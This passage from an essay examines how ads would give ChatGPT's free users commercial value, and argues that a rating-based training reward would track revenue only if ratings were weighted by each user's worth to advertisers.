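Advertising would also give free users commercial value. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reports that OpenAI plans to earn roughly $110 billion from free users by 2030, probably in large part from ads. Their reactions would then be closer to a market signal, but not the same as one. Almost 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, and advertisers pay far less to reach them. Pinterest, for example, earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. If ChatGPT earned about the higher amount from each of a tenth of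 its users and the lower amount from each of the rest, that tenth would bring in about 80% of its advertising revenue. Yet if training weighted all ratings equally, a thumbs-up from someone in India would count as much as one from an American. A company that wanted the reward to track revenue would have to weight ratings by what each user is worth to advertisers.
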